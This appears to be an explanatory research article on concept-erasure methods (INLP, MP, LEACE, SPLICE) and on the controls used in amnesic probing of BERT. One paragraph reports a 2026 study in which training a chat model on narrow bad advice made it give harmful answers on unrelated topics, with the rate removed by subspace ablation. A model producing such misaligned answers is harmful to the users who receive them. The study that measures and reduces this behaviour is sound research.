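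To check for collateral damage, Kumon and Yanaka trained a linear probe to translate the content words one by one, which requires no grammar. In the full model, the share of sentences with every content word correct fell from 90.1% to 88.8% after they erased phrase boundaries, and to 90.0% after they erased dependency labels. The largest loss in any version of the model was about 7 points. A retrained probe is a lenient test, and the study did not include INLP. Still, the result makes it less likely that LEACE's effects on BERT are small only because the method is weak.

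These results suggest that most of INLP's extra damage is collateral, but the damage from losing c-pos itself is uncertain. LEACE's figure of 4 points could be too low if BERT still uses nonlinear traces of the tags, or too high if the output layer handles the edited vectors poorly.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare INLP's effect on word prediction with that of MP or LEACE in models larger than BERT. One obstacle is that INLP does too much damage to use throughout a network; Belrose and colleagues write that applying it to several layers turns a model's output into gibberish. The study closest in scale, by Avitan and colleagues, measured what probes could extract rather than what the models predicted.

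Their new method, MANCE, could help settle the question. It removes nonlinear traces in small steps that keep each vector close to those the model produces naturally. Its strongest version reduced the neural network's accuracy to the majority baseline on average, while the preserved concept lost at most three points in 37 of 39 cases. If word prediction got much worse after MANCE than after LEACE, that would suggest that BERT relies on part-of-speech information that LEACE leaves behind.

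## What can removing random directions correct, and where does it mislead?

The random-direction control compares the damage from INLP with the damage from removing an equal number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues require INLP to do more damage than random removal before they conclude that it removed directions that matter for word prediction.

Removing random directions can test whether any edit of the same size would have done as much damage as INLP. The difference is clear for masked c-pos, where INLP lowered accuracy by 24 points and removing an equal number of random directions lowered it by 2 or 3. The comparison doesn't explain why INLP's directions matter more. It is also fair only if the two edits are the same size, which removing equal numbers of directions doesn't guarantee.

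### Round-by-round curves

Elazar and colleagues compared INLP with random removal on masked words after every round and found a consistent gap between the accuracy curves. This comparison doesn't depend on when INLP stops.

A curve can also show differences that are not visible at the end points. For masked dep, INLP and the control tied at the end because both had emptied the vectors, so only the earlier rounds can show whether INLP's directions mattered more.

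However, INLP can reduce accuracy more than random removal does, even when its labels are meaningless. Elazar and colleagues also ran it on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns arbitrary labels to words. Accuracy fell more slowly than with the real labels, but still faster than under random removal. Their explanation is that a classifier can learn arbitrary labels only by recognising particular words, so INLP removes information about word identity that the output layer needs.

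### How large is a random edit?

Take a vector x with d numbers, and choose d directions u₁, …, u_d at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components of x along them add up to its squared length:

(u₁·x)² + … + (u_d·x)² = ‖x‖²

If the directions are random, none is special, so the squared component of x along each averages ‖x‖²/d. Removing k of them therefore removes, on average, a fraction k/d of the squared length.

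This also gives the cosine similarity between the original vector x and the edited vector Px. The part that an orthogonal projection removes is at right angles to the part that remains, so x·Px = ‖Px‖², and

cosine = ‖Px‖² / (‖x‖ ‖Px‖) = ‖Px‖ / ‖x‖ ≈ √(1 − k/d)

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues published the cosines for their random controls, so the formula can be checked against them. Several controls removed the same number of directions, so some rows have more than one measurement.

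| Random directions removed, of 768 | Predicted cosine | Measured cosines |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.992 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.97 |
| 41 | 0.973 | 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 |
| 45 | 0.970 | 0.96, 0.97, 0.97, 0.99 |
| 240 | 0.829 | 0.83, 0.83 |
| 738 | 0.198 | 0.19 |
| 765 | 0.063 | 0.05 |

The f-pos and c-pos entries are probably swapped in the table's unmasked results for LEACE and its control. The control's figures, 0.97 for 12 directions and 0.99 for 45, are the two that fit worst, and each would fit well in the other's place. LEACE's own unmasked cosines, 0.89 for c-pos and 0.95 for f-pos, also look reversed, because c-pos is the smaller edit everywhere else.

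The measured cosine was −0.04 with 779 random directions and −0.03 with 900. An orthogonal projection can't produce a negative cosine, so these values must come from rounding error in vectors that should be exactly zero.

The size of a random edit is also quite predictable. Removing 240 random directions from a single vector reduces its squared length by 31% on average, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

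Losing 31% of the squared length sounds serious, but BERT's accuracy barely changes. The reason is that a random projection has no preferred direction, so averaged over all possible draws it simply shrinks the vector:

average of Px = (1 − k/d) x

BERT's output layer scores each word by taking the dot product of the word's embedding with this vector and adding a fixed bias. Removing 240 random directions multiplies each dot product by about 0.69 on average, which tends to leave the highest-scoring word in first place. Any particular draw of directions also adds some noise to the scores, and as k grows, the noise becomes larger relative to the shrunken dot products.

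Together, the two BERT studies show how accuracy responds to random removal in the unmasked condition, where it starts at 94.12%.

| Random directions removed | Average share of squared length removed | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6% | 94.05%, 93.95% |
| 45 | 5.9% | 93.85%, 94.01% |
| 240 | 31% | 90.21% |
| 264 | 34% | 89.65% |
| 585 | 76% | 56.47% |
| 738 | 96% | 12.31% |
| 765 | 99.6% | 4.86% |
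| 779 | 100% | 4.67% |

When random directions are removed, accuracy hardly changes until about a third of the space is gone, and later it collapses. The control is therefore least informative when it has barely reduced accuracy or when accuracy has already collapsed. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried setting randomly chosen coordinates to zero instead of removing random directions, and got the same results.

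### Too harsh at high counts

In the reproduction, INLP failed the control on dep and f-pos in both conditions, but this may be partly due to how the researchers matched the two edits.

The random control for unmasked dep removed 779 directions, the same nominal count as INLP. INLP's 779 weight vectors overlapped, so removing them left roughly 110 dimensions. Random directions are practically never linearly dependent, so the first 768 span the whole space, and removing all 779 turns every vector into zero. BERT then has to predict the same word every time, and the control's 4.67% accuracy is presumably how often that word is correct.

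A fairer control would remove as many random directions as the rank that INLP actually removed. Neither study ran this control, but its result can be roughly estimated from their tables. Accuracy should fall as more random directions are removed, so the result should lie between those published for the nearest smaller and larger counts. These counts are 585 and 738 for the unmasked condition, and 240 and 675 for the masked condition.

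| Condition and labels | Accuracy after INLP | Random control as run | INLP's measured rank drop | Estimated range for a rank-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked dep | 8.74% | 4.67% (779 directions) | 629 | 12.31% to 56.47% |
| Unmasked f-pos | 14.60% | 4.86% (765) | 617 | 12.31% to 56.47% |
| Masked dep | 16.96% | 9.24% (738) | 425 | 24.69% to 54.55% |
| Masked f-pos | 13.94% | 4.67% (900) | 440 | 24.69% to 54.55% |

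In three of the four cases, the bottom of the range is above INLP's accuracy, so INLP would have done more damage than a rank-matched control. For unmasked f-pos, the range is too wide to settle the comparison, but linear interpolation between its ends gives about 47% at 617 directions, far above INLP's 14.60%. Raising INLP's rank drop by 29, to correct for the probable error in the starting rank, lowers the estimate to about 39%.

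This is an inference from the tables, not an experimental result. It combines random controls from two studies, which seems reasonable because both started from the same accuracies and their masked controls with 240 directions differ by only 0.26 points (54.55% and 54.29%). If the inference is right, INLP fails the control on dep and f-pos largely because of a rank mismatch. Even if INLP passed a rank-matched control, that would not show that losing the labels caused the damage.

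Nominal matching can't explain the original study's positive results. INLP did more damage than the original random edits in five of the six c-pos, f-pos and dep comparisons, even though the random edits removed at least as much rank. The same holds for the round-by-round curves.

### Too lenient at low counts

MP and LEACE remove few directions, which creates the opposite problem, a control that changes the vectors too little. The control for c-pos removes 12 random directions, or about 1.6% of the squared length. MP's edit for unmasked c-pos leaves a cosine of 0.91 between the original and edited vectors, so it removes about 1 − 0.91² = 17%, more than ten times as much. MP removes more because the class means differ along directions in which BERT's vectors have unusually large components, whereas random directions are spread evenly over the space. MP could therefore pass this control merely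 by making a bigger edit.

Some of the random-direction controls for INLP happen to match MP's edits in size. MP's edit for unmasked dep has a cosine of 0.83, the same as removing 240 random directions. Removing those directions lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, with a KL divergence of 0.47, while MP lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, with a KL divergence of 0.89. For unmasked f-pos, MP's cosine is 0.80. The closest match is the original study's control with 264 random directions, which should have a cosine of 0.81. It lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 28.7 for MP. So size alone doesn't explain MP's effect on either label.

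The evidence for LEACE on unmasked c-pos is weaker, because removing 240 random directions did as much damage as LEACE. LEACE moved the vectors less than this control did, so a random control that moved them by the same amount as LEACE would probably have done less damage, but the difference might be small.

The protocol's rule also sets no minimum for how much more an edit must lower accuracy than random removal does. In Elazar and colleagues' masked experiments, random removal lowered accuracy by 0.25 points for phrase beginnings and 0.44 for phrase endings, while INLP lowered it by 0.82 and 1.52. Both labels therefore pass, with differences of about 0.6 and 1.1 points.

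The same leniency affects recent work on much larger models. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied why training a chat model on narrow bad advice can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Nadaf removed a subspace of at most four directions from each of three layers during this training. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%.

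Each layer's vectors have 5,120 dimensions, so four random directions carry less than 0.1% of the squared length on average. Nadaf points out that the chosen subspace carries a much larger share. The control therefore doesn't show whether the result depends on this particular subspace or whether removing any other "direction the model measurably uses" would have worked too. Nadaf drew the random subspace only once and reused it in three training runs, so the runs don't measure how much the result varies between random subspaces.

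Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* that matching the size of the edit doesn't fully solve the problem. They tried to stop language models from repeating personal data memorised from synthetic medical records. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions intended to correspond to separate features. For each kind of personal data, they chose the feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the memorised text. They compared suppressing that feature with editing along random directions, changing the vectors by the same amount at each position.

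At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the feature chosen for names had a much larger effect than uniformly random directions. Lee and colleagues then drew 20 other directions at random from the autoencoder's dictionary, and 14 had a larger effect than the chosen feature. A uniformly random direction is nearly at right angles to the region where the model's vectors lie, so a direction from within that region can have a larger effect than a uniformly random one even if it is unrelated to names. At a deeper layer of the same model, the feature chosen for names passed this stricter test, and none of 20 dictionary directions came close to its effect.

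### Does subtracting the control help?

If random removal measures the damage that any edit of the same size would do, it is tempting to subtract it and attribute the rest to the concept. Suppose that INLP's damage is the sum of C, the damage from losing the concept, and L, the damage from everything else it removes. If the random edit does damage R, then subtracting it gives

(C + L) − R = C + (L − R)

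This equals C only if the other information that INLP removes matters exactly as much as what a random edit removes. The table applies the subtraction to the 2025 results. Each entry is the drop in accuracy after the edit minus the drop under that method's random control, in percentage points.

| Labels | INLP, unmasked / masked | MP, unmasked / masked | LEACE, unmasked / masked |
|---|---|---|---|
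| c-pos | 17.3 / 21.0 | 7.2 / 8.3 | 3.8 / 6.3 |
| f-pos | −9.7 / −9.3 | 28.5 / 22.5 | 23.1 / 19.0 |
| dep | −4.1 / −7.7 | 14.5 / 12.1 | 6.9 / 8.3 |

For c-pos, the subtraction removes little of the inflation. INLP's figure is still more than twice MP's and three to five times LEACE's. If MP's figure is close to the true value of C, at least 10 of INLP's 17 points in the unmasked condition are collateral damage that the control did not remove.

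For f-pos and dep, the subtraction produces negative numbers, which can't measure how much BERT relies on a label. It also reverses the order of the labels. Of the three labels, only c-pos matters by INLP's figures, whereas f-pos has the largest effect under both MP and LEACE.

The floor on accuracy also distorts the comparison. In the original study, removing 738 random directions lowered unmasked accuracy on dep to 12.31%, only 7.6 points above BERT's 4.67% accuracy on empty vectors. The difference between INLP and the control could therefore not have exceeded 7.6 points. The actual difference was 5.3 points, which does not show that BERT makes little use of dependency labels.

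### Are INLP's later directions random?

Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that once a concept is linearly guarded, further rounds of INLP do about the same as removing random directions. The published cosines help to reconcile this finding with INLP's large excess over random removal on c-pos.

INLP's cosine of 0.80 for unmasked c-pos means that it removed about 36% of the squared length. About 17% lies along the differences between the class means, which linear guarding requires deleting. If INLP's edit contains these directions, the remaining 19% or so is spread over about 187 other directions, at 0.10% each. An average random direction carries 1/768, or 0.13%. The masked figures give almost the same result, 0.11%. In terms of length, then, most of the directions that INLP removes do look like random ones. (These are rough figures, because they come from average cosines and because INLP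 had not quite achieved linear guarding in the unmasked condition.)

INLP lowered accuracy more than MP and the removal of random directions combined. In the unmasked condition, MP lowered accuracy by 7.3 points and removing 240 random directions lowered it by 3.9, a total of about 11, while INLP lowered it by 21. In the masked condition, the total is also about 11 and INLP's drop is 24.

One possible explanation is that the SVMs pick out directions that are short but important to the output layer, such as those encoding other properties of the word. Another is that the two kinds of damage aren't additive. Once the class differences are gone, the gap between the right word's score and the other words' scores may be smaller, so that losing even random directions changes more predictions.

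The two findings also concern different outcomes. Haghighatkhah and colleagues measured similarities and associations between static word vectors, with no trained output layer involved. They also weighted their random directions by variance, which the BERT studies did not. Neither BERT study tested word prediction after applying MP and then removing random directions. Such a test could show whether INLP's surplus directions are more harmful than random ones.

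### Erasing the answer itself

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because nobody knows how much BERT really relies on part of speech. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, therefore tested amnesic probing on a task where the correct answer depends on two known features.

The task is natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the dataset, the second sentence replaces one noun phrase of the first with a more general, more specific or unrelated one. "She bought an apple" implies "she bought a fruit", but "she didn't buy an apple" doesn't imply "she didn't buy a fruit". The answer depends on the relation between the two phrases (the lexical relation) and on whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of the inference (its monotonicity). The dataset's design makes these two features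 independent.

Rozanova and colleagues took the vector that each of five trained models passes to its final classifier and used INLP to erase each feature separately, then both together. As a check, they also erased the correct answer. If amnesic probing works, erasing both features or the answer should ruin performance. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. HELP is an additional training set that improves RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on this kind of inference.

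| Model | Accuracy before | Lexical relation erased | Monotonicity erased | Both erased | Answer erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with HELP | 80% | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −1.6 |
| RoBERTa, trained further in another way | 80% | +0.1 | 0.0 | −1.7 | −16.5 |
| RoBERTa | 57% | +9.0 | −0.4 | −2.3 | +0.1 |
| BERT with HELP | 46% | +0.3 | −2.4 | +13.7 | 0.0 |
| BERT | 49–51% | +1.1 | −6.3 | +7.5 | 0.0 |

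The first two models matter most because they perform well and probes can find both features in their vectors. Erasing the features lowered the models' accuracy by less than two points in every case. Removing a few random directions also had no effect, so by the protocol's rule there is no evidence that these models use either feature. Yet the correct answers depend only on these two features. The models might have found other cues that happen to predict the answer, but Rozanova and colleagues think it unlikely that they would do so while also clearly representing features they never use.

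They suspect that INLP removed too little. The features have only two and three classes, so each round deletes few directions, and the vectors may hold redundant copies of the same information. This casts doubt on the original study's conclusion that unmasked BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries, since the phrase-boundary labels also have only two classes.

Trying to erase the answer with INLP changed the accuracy of a probe for the answer by less than half a point in the two BERT models. It erased almost nothing, so the zeros in the last column are expected. In RoBERTa with HELP, the probe's accuracy fell from 78% to 41%, but the model still answered 78% of the questions correctly.

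A purely linear classifier could hardly do this, because it would itself be a linear probe with 78% accuracy. Rozanova and colleagues describe the final classification layer as linear, but in standard RoBERTa a nonlinear layer comes before it. If their models had that layer, it could have used nonlinear traces of the answer, which INLP doesn't try to remove. In that case, removing more linear directions might not have helped, and the failure would be weaker evidence about the number of directions than they suggest.

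### Luck in a single draw

Rozanova and colleagues also reversed the usual control by keeping a small number of random directions and deleting everything else. Accuracy varied unpredictably with the number of directions they kept. Three random directions could match the original model's accuracy or leave it far lower. They warn that a researcher who relies on one random baseline could wrongly conclude that a feature is irrelevant because of a lucky draw.

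The size formula helps explain why the variation is so large. The larger RoBERTa models have vectors with 1,024 numbers, and three random directions retain on average 0.3% of a vector's squared length. The standard deviation of that share is about 0.24 percentage points, almost as large as the average. Controls for INLP can also leave only a few directions. For unmasked f-pos, the reproduction removed 765 random directions from BERT's vectors, which left three.

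Repeating the random draws a few times would reveal this kind of variation, but Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report only one run of each control. Two of their unmasked controls each removed 41 random directions and had KL divergences of 0.28 and 0.02. The larger figure may be a misprint, since both masked controls with 41 directions had 0.03, but one run of each control isn't enough to tell. The *LEACE* paper dealt with this problem by drawing a new random subspace for each batch of text and averaging the results.

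### Keeping only the probe's directions

Because deleting a few directions told them so little, Rozanova and colleagues proposed mnestic probing, which keeps the directions that INLP finds and deletes all the others. If P is INLP's projection, amnesic probing passes Px to the model's classifier, and mnestic probing passes

(I − P)x = x − Px

In the earlier two-number example, deleting the probe's direction moved the noun from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6). Mnestic probing moves it to (1.2, 1.6), and the two results add up to the original vector. Amnesic probing tests whether the model still performs well without the probe's directions, while mnestic probing tests how well it performs with only those directions.

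The researchers started with the directions from the first round of INLP, added those from each later round, and measured accuracy each time. Accuracy rose sharply at once with the directions for the answer or for both features together, much faster than with random directions. The directions for the lexical relation worked nearly as well. Accuracy did not rise much faster with the monotonicity directions than with random ones, so the researchers did not conclude that the monotonicity directions are critical to the models' answers.

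These results fit the design of the task better than the amnesic ones, which showed no sign that the classifiers used either feature. They also suggest that the probe's directions carry information the classifiers can use, even though deleting those directions often made no difference. One would expect this combination if the vectors store the same information in several places.

Mnestic probing still needs a random comparison, because restoring enough directions, even random ones, must eventually return accuracy to normal. Rozanova and colleagues recommend testing several random subspaces of each size, and caution that the probe's directions may include features that merely correlate with the intended one. Overremoval also limits the method. For unmasked dep, INLP removes more than 600 of BERT's 768 dimensions, so a model that keeps only those dimensions still has most of its vector. For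 labels like these, only the first few rounds could show whether the probe's directions are especially useful.

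## Which other controls separate overremoval from real use of the concept?

Comparisons with random directions can show that INLP's directions matter more than arbitrary ones, but not that part of speech is the reason. The selectivity control tests this by giving the erased labels back to the model. In the original BERT experiments, this restored word prediction when the labels were coarse parts of speech, but not when they were dependency labels. But the control also retrains BERT's output layer, which may explain much of the recovery.

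### Returning the labels

Elazar and colleagues trained a vector of 32 numbers for each label, together with an enlarged output layer, while keeping the rest of BERT fixed. The table shows word accuracy after this step in their 2021 results and in the 2025 reproduction by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues.

| Condition | Labels | INLP, 2021 | INLP, 2025 | MP, 2025 | LEACE, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
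| Unmasked (94.12% before the edit) | c-pos | 97.26% | 96.56% | 96.80% | 96.79% |
| | f-pos | 92.68% | 92.23% | 96.81% | 96.83% |
| | dep | 73.78% | 87.06% | 96.75% | 96.58% |
| Masked (56.98% before the edit) | c-pos | 66.49% | 64.63% | 65.09% | 64.78% |
| | f-pos | 59.51% | 63.97% | 66.95% | 66.80% |
| | dep | 20.46% | 61.95% | 64.72% | 64.41% |

The lowest figure, 20.46% for masked dep, comes from an edit that had removed the information in the vectors, so it is roughly how often a trained output layer can guess a hidden word from its dependency label alone.

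Many of the other figures are higher than BERT's accuracy before the edit, so the pre-edit accuracy is the wrong benchmark. Labels help even when nothing has been erased. When Elazar and colleagues added them to unedited vectors and trained the output layer, accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points, to about 97% or 98%. Compared with that result, INLP's unmasked edits in 2021 lowered accuracy by at most 1 point on c-pos, by 4 to 5 points on f-pos and by 23 to 24 points on dep.

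The masked benchmark must be even higher relative to the starting accuracy, because the true label is a clue to the hidden word. Elazar and colleagues give no figure for this benchmark, but the f-pos result suggests that accuracy fell short of it. Fine tags contain nearly all the information in coarse ones, so returning them should help at least as much. Yet accuracy reached only 59.51% for f-pos, 7 points lower than for c-pos. INLP had probably destroyed other information in the f-pos case, even though accuracy ended above its starting value.

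### The effect of retraining

A retrained output layer can learn to read information that the original layer could not decode. In the 2025 results for unmasked f-pos, BERT's accuracy after INLP was 14.60% with the original layer and 92.23% with a retrained layer that also received the labels. The labels alone can't explain the higher accuracy, because one of 45 tags can't identify a word in a vocabulary of about 30,000. The edited vectors must still have held most of the information about which word it was, so the 80-point drop in accuracy with the original layer greatly overstates how much information INLP removed.

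The published gains from returning the labels are also misleading. To add the labels, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to remove a component of the output layer, and that removal alone ruined word prediction. After MP erased unmasked c-pos, accuracy was 86.87% with the original layer but 0.19% with the altered one. The reported recovery from 0.19% to 96.80% therefore mostly reverses the damage caused by altering the output layer.

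Separating the two effects takes four runs, all with a retrained output layer. The 2021 study provides two of them for unmasked words:

| Input to the retrained layer | Original vectors | Vectors after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Without labels | Not reported | Not reported |
| With labels | About 97–98% | 97.26% (c-pos), 92.68% (f-pos), 73.78% (dep) |

The difference between the two columns in the bottom row estimates how much information INLP removed that the labels cannot replace. The difference between the two rows in the right-hand column would show how much the labels contribute. For example, if accuracy after INLP returned to 90% without the labels, their absence could explain little of the original drop.

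No study appears to have retrained BERT's word-prediction layer on edited vectors without adding the labels back. Researchers have done the equivalent for other tasks, such as predicting professions from biographies after erasing gender.

Retraining also hides the damage an edit does by moving vectors too far. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proves that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions after either one, provided the loss has a single best solution. MP and LEACE delete the same directions in theory, and their results in the selectivity control differ by at most 0.3 points. With the original output layer, however, MP did about twice as much damage as LEACE on unmasked c-pos and dep.

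Full recovery after the labels are returned doesn't prove that INLP removed only the target concept. Elazar and colleagues point out that INLP may also have removed unrelated properties for which the labels let the model compensate. If INLP removed a feature that the label largely determines, such as whether a word is a function word, returning the label restores that feature too.

### Better-matched random edits

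The standard random-direction control matches INLP's nominal direction count. Other random edits match it more closely, but each leaves something uncontrolled.

| Random edit | What it holds fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-matched directions | Measured rank drop | Variance removed |
| Variance-matched directions | Rank and variance removed | How much the model uses the directions |
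| Usage-matched directions | The model's sensitivity to the directions | The information they carry |
| The same method with shuffled labels | Classifier, class sizes and number of rounds | Variance removed |

For an orthogonal projection P, the share of variance removed is

tr[(I − P)Σ] / tr(Σ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Uniformly random directions usually remove much less variance than learned ones. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a direction fitted to annotated scores carried 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance in five sets of vectors. Random directions carried 0.049% to 0.259% on average, and none of 500 draws matched the learned direction.

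One remedy is to favour high-variance directions. Suppose the vectors vary along three uncorrelated axes with variances 8, 1 and 1. A uniformly random direction has an average variance of 3.3. Picking an axis with probability proportional to its variance raises the average to 6.6. Haghighatkhah and colleagues weighted their random directions by variance, but weighting alone doesn't guarantee a match with the share of variance INLP removes. An exact match requires choosing the angle too. A direction halfway between the axes with variances 8 and 1 has a variance of 4.5, and other angles between those axes give any variance from 1 to 8. A researcher can adjust a random subspace this way until it has the same rank and variance share as INLP's edit.

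Variance is only a rough guide to what a model uses. In the study of emergent misalignment, the random control matched only rank, layers and type of operation. Nadaf lists a usage-matched control, which would have removed other directions that the model uses just as heavily, among the experiments not run.

Removing random directions that matter as much to the outcome as the concept's directions is a less suitable control for amnesic probing, where the outcome is word prediction itself. If both removals did equal damage, it would only mean that BERT relies on other information as heavily as on part of speech, which is no evidence that BERT doesn't use part of speech.

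The number of random draws also matters. A concept direction that is no better than a random one has a 1 in 11 chance of beating ten random draws, so a single test at the 5% level needs at least 19 draws. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) used ten draws for each of 472 pairs of concept and model, and the concept direction outperformed the random directions in every comparison. Luck can't explain that result, but the draws were uniform, and the paper acknowledges that this baseline "measures dimensionality rather than concept structure". The comparison also excluded pairs in which removing the concept direction did not reduce the separation between classes.

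*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) provides a way to estimate how much single draws vary. It uses a matrix G, built from the model's gradients, which measures the model's sensitivity to each direction. Relative to its average, the sensitivity of one random direction has a variance of about

2 / PR(G)

where PR(G), the participation ratio, is the effective number of directions over which the sensitivity is spread. With a participation ratio of 50, the standard deviation is 20% of the average. With 8, it is 50%, so a model whose sensitivity is concentrated in few directions needs more draws.

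### Shuffled labels

Another control runs the same erasure method after shuffling the labels among the words. The shuffled labels carry no information about part of speech, so INLP's usual stopping rule would end the run almost immediately. The shuffled run therefore needs the same fixed number of rounds as the real one.

Comparing against shuffled labels seems fair because only the meaning of the labels changes, but the edits may still differ in size. When two classes are random samples of the same words, the difference between their means is mostly noise. The covariance of this noise is proportional to Σ, so it is largest in the directions where the vectors vary most. MP with shuffled labels therefore behaves like a random edit weighted by variance.

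If INLP uses least-squares classifiers, shuffled labels tend to make it remove directions with little variance. The classifier's weights are the difference between the class means multiplied by Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the representations, so with shuffled labels the covariance of the weights is proportional to Σ⁻¹. The shuffled edit may therefore be even smaller than a uniformly random one. An SVM may behave somewhat differently. With either classifier, a comparison with shuffled labels should report how much variance each edit removes.

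*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) combines several of these controls. The study erased 63 known signal features from three models trained on brain recordings, across five medical tasks. It compared each erasure with a random subspace, shuffled targets and random noise as a target, and fitted a new probe to check what remained. The models appeared to use the feature in 648 of 945 cases. Of these controls, that count used only the random subspace, whose dimension matched the number of values in the target, not necessarily the rank of the edit.

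### Testing other information directly

Measuring unrelated properties before and after the edit is a more direct way to look for collateral damage. Canby and colleagues do this with validation probes, which are trained only on the original vectors and then kept fixed.

Their scores for completeness and selectivity rely on total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a concept with k values,

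completeness = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] × distance from equal probabilities

selectivity = 1 − distance between predictions before and after / largest possible distance

Completeness measures how fully an edit removes the target concept, and selectivity measures how little it changes some other property. Suppose an edit is meant to erase whether a subject is singular or plural, but the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8. That is 0.3 from equal probabilities, out of a possible 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. If the same edit moves a probe for another noun in the sentence from 0.9 to 0.7, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.78.

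That is also INLP's selectivity score in BERT's final layer. Its completeness is 0.33, which means the validation probe still gave one answer a probability of about 0.83 on average. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into reliability, their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. INLP's reliability is 0.46. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to reverse the concept instead of deleting it, has a reliability of 0.83, with perfect completeness and a selectivity of 0.72.

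They attribute INLP's low score mainly to the difficulty of defining a deleted concept. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so there is no natural example of what the edited vector should look like. The scoring rule may also lower the score. About 70% of the subjects in the test data are singular, and a probe that output this proportion after a perfect erasure would score only 0.6.

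A validation probe can also confuse correlated properties. In the test sentences with a second noun, that noun is singular 86% of the time when the subject is singular and 71% of the time when the subject is plural. Canby and colleagues therefore trained the validation probes on a subset in which the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were independent. They left the correlation in INLP's training data, as most real experiments would.

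Their tests removed at most 40 directions, so they don't measure INLP's selectivity when it removes hundreds. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scores on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but only to evaluate methods that change a concept's value, not INLP.

Another test is to erase a narrower concept of the same kind and check whether accuracy falls only on inputs that depend on it. Kumon and Yanaka did this with LEACE in their small translation model. On sentences with unfamiliar phrases attached to the subject, erasing phrase structure for subjects reduced accuracy almost as much as erasing all phrase structure, while erasing it for direct objects improved accuracy. General damage would be unlikely to lower accuracy in the first case and raise it in the second.

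Their check that the erasure was complete is weaker. For almost all edits, a new probe labelled every word correctly in 0% of sentences, but this criterion is very strict. A probe with an independent 50% chance of labelling each word correctly would get a whole ten-word sentence right only 0.1% of the time.

### Protecting other information

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* introduces SPLICE, an edit that erases one concept while protecting the covariance between the vectors and a second set of labels. If Σ_XZ is the cross-covariance with the erased concept and Σ_XY the cross-covariance with the protected labels, the projection must satisfy

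PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY

Among the projections that do, SPLICE chooses the one that moves the vectors least.

Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. The concept covaries with them along (1, 0) and the protected property along (0.6, 0.8). LEACE deletes the first coordinate, which reduces the protected covariance to (0, 0.8). SPLICE instead computes

(x₁, x₂) ↦ (0.75x₂, x₂)

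This sends (1, 0) to zero and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. Both edits remove all of x₁, so a retrained classifier would do equally well after either. A fixed output layer can benefit from SPLICE because the protected property still covaries with the vectors in the same way. However, SPLICE makes a larger mean squared change, 1.56 instead of 1.

In amnesic probing, SPLICE could preserve information about a suspected confound, such as a word's position in the sentence. If erasing part of speech did much less damage when position was preserved, the loss of position information would probably explain part of the original damage.

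SPLICE can't protect word identity while removing part of speech. If every word had only one tag, the covariance with "noun" would be the sum of the covariances with all the individual nouns. Preserving the covariance with every word would then also preserve the part-of-speech information that SPLICE is meant to remove. Some words have several tags, but the conflict remains for the many that have one.

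### A protocol for part of speech

These controls can be combined in a single experiment on c-pos. No published study includes all of the following steps.

1. Divide the labelled words into three sets: one for fitting the edits, one for deciding when to stop, and one for training and testing new classifiers. Choose the classifier, its penalty and the stopping rule in advance, since Jin and colleagues show that the number of rounds depends on such choices.
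2. Run INLP and record word accuracy and KL divergence after every round, using BERT's original output layer. Record the rank and the share of variance removed as well. For an orthogonal projection, the rank removed is tr(I − P), which avoids the errors that arise when software estimates the rank of the data.
3. Mark the first round after which a new linear classifier has no lower loss on held-out words than a constant guess. This is where INLP achieves linear guarding, as far as the test can detect. If it never does, report that.
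4. Fit MP and LEACE to the same words and apply the same tests. LEACE is not an orthogonal projection, so report its rank and the mean squared change instead of the variance formula.
5. At each INLP round, compare the damage with at least 20 random edits that match its rank and variance. Also apply MP and then remove random directions until the total rank and variance match INLP's. Run INLP once more with shuffled labels.
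6. Retrain the output layer on the original vectors and on each set of edited vectors, both with and without labels.
7. Probe other properties, such as word position, number, tense and word frequency, with both fixed and newly trained probes.

Measuring accuracy at the guarding mark separates the damage done before it from the damage done after. In the 2025 results for unmasked c-pos, accuracy fell by 7 points after MP and 21 after INLP. If INLP's drop were also about 7 points at the mark and then grew no faster than under MP plus random directions, most of the other 14 points would come from unnecessary rounds. If the drop were already 15 points at the mark, stopping there would not have prevented that loss. If the drop grew faster after the mark than under the random edits, that would suggest that the later rounds remove something else BERT uses.

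Linear erasure can leave nonlinear traces of part of speech, so a test can still underestimate how much BERT relies on it. Avitan and colleagues' CovMatch partly checks for this by removing the directions in which two classes differ most in spread, even if their means are equal. Applying it after LEACE could show whether these differences affect word prediction, but the method would have to be extended to handle 12 tags.

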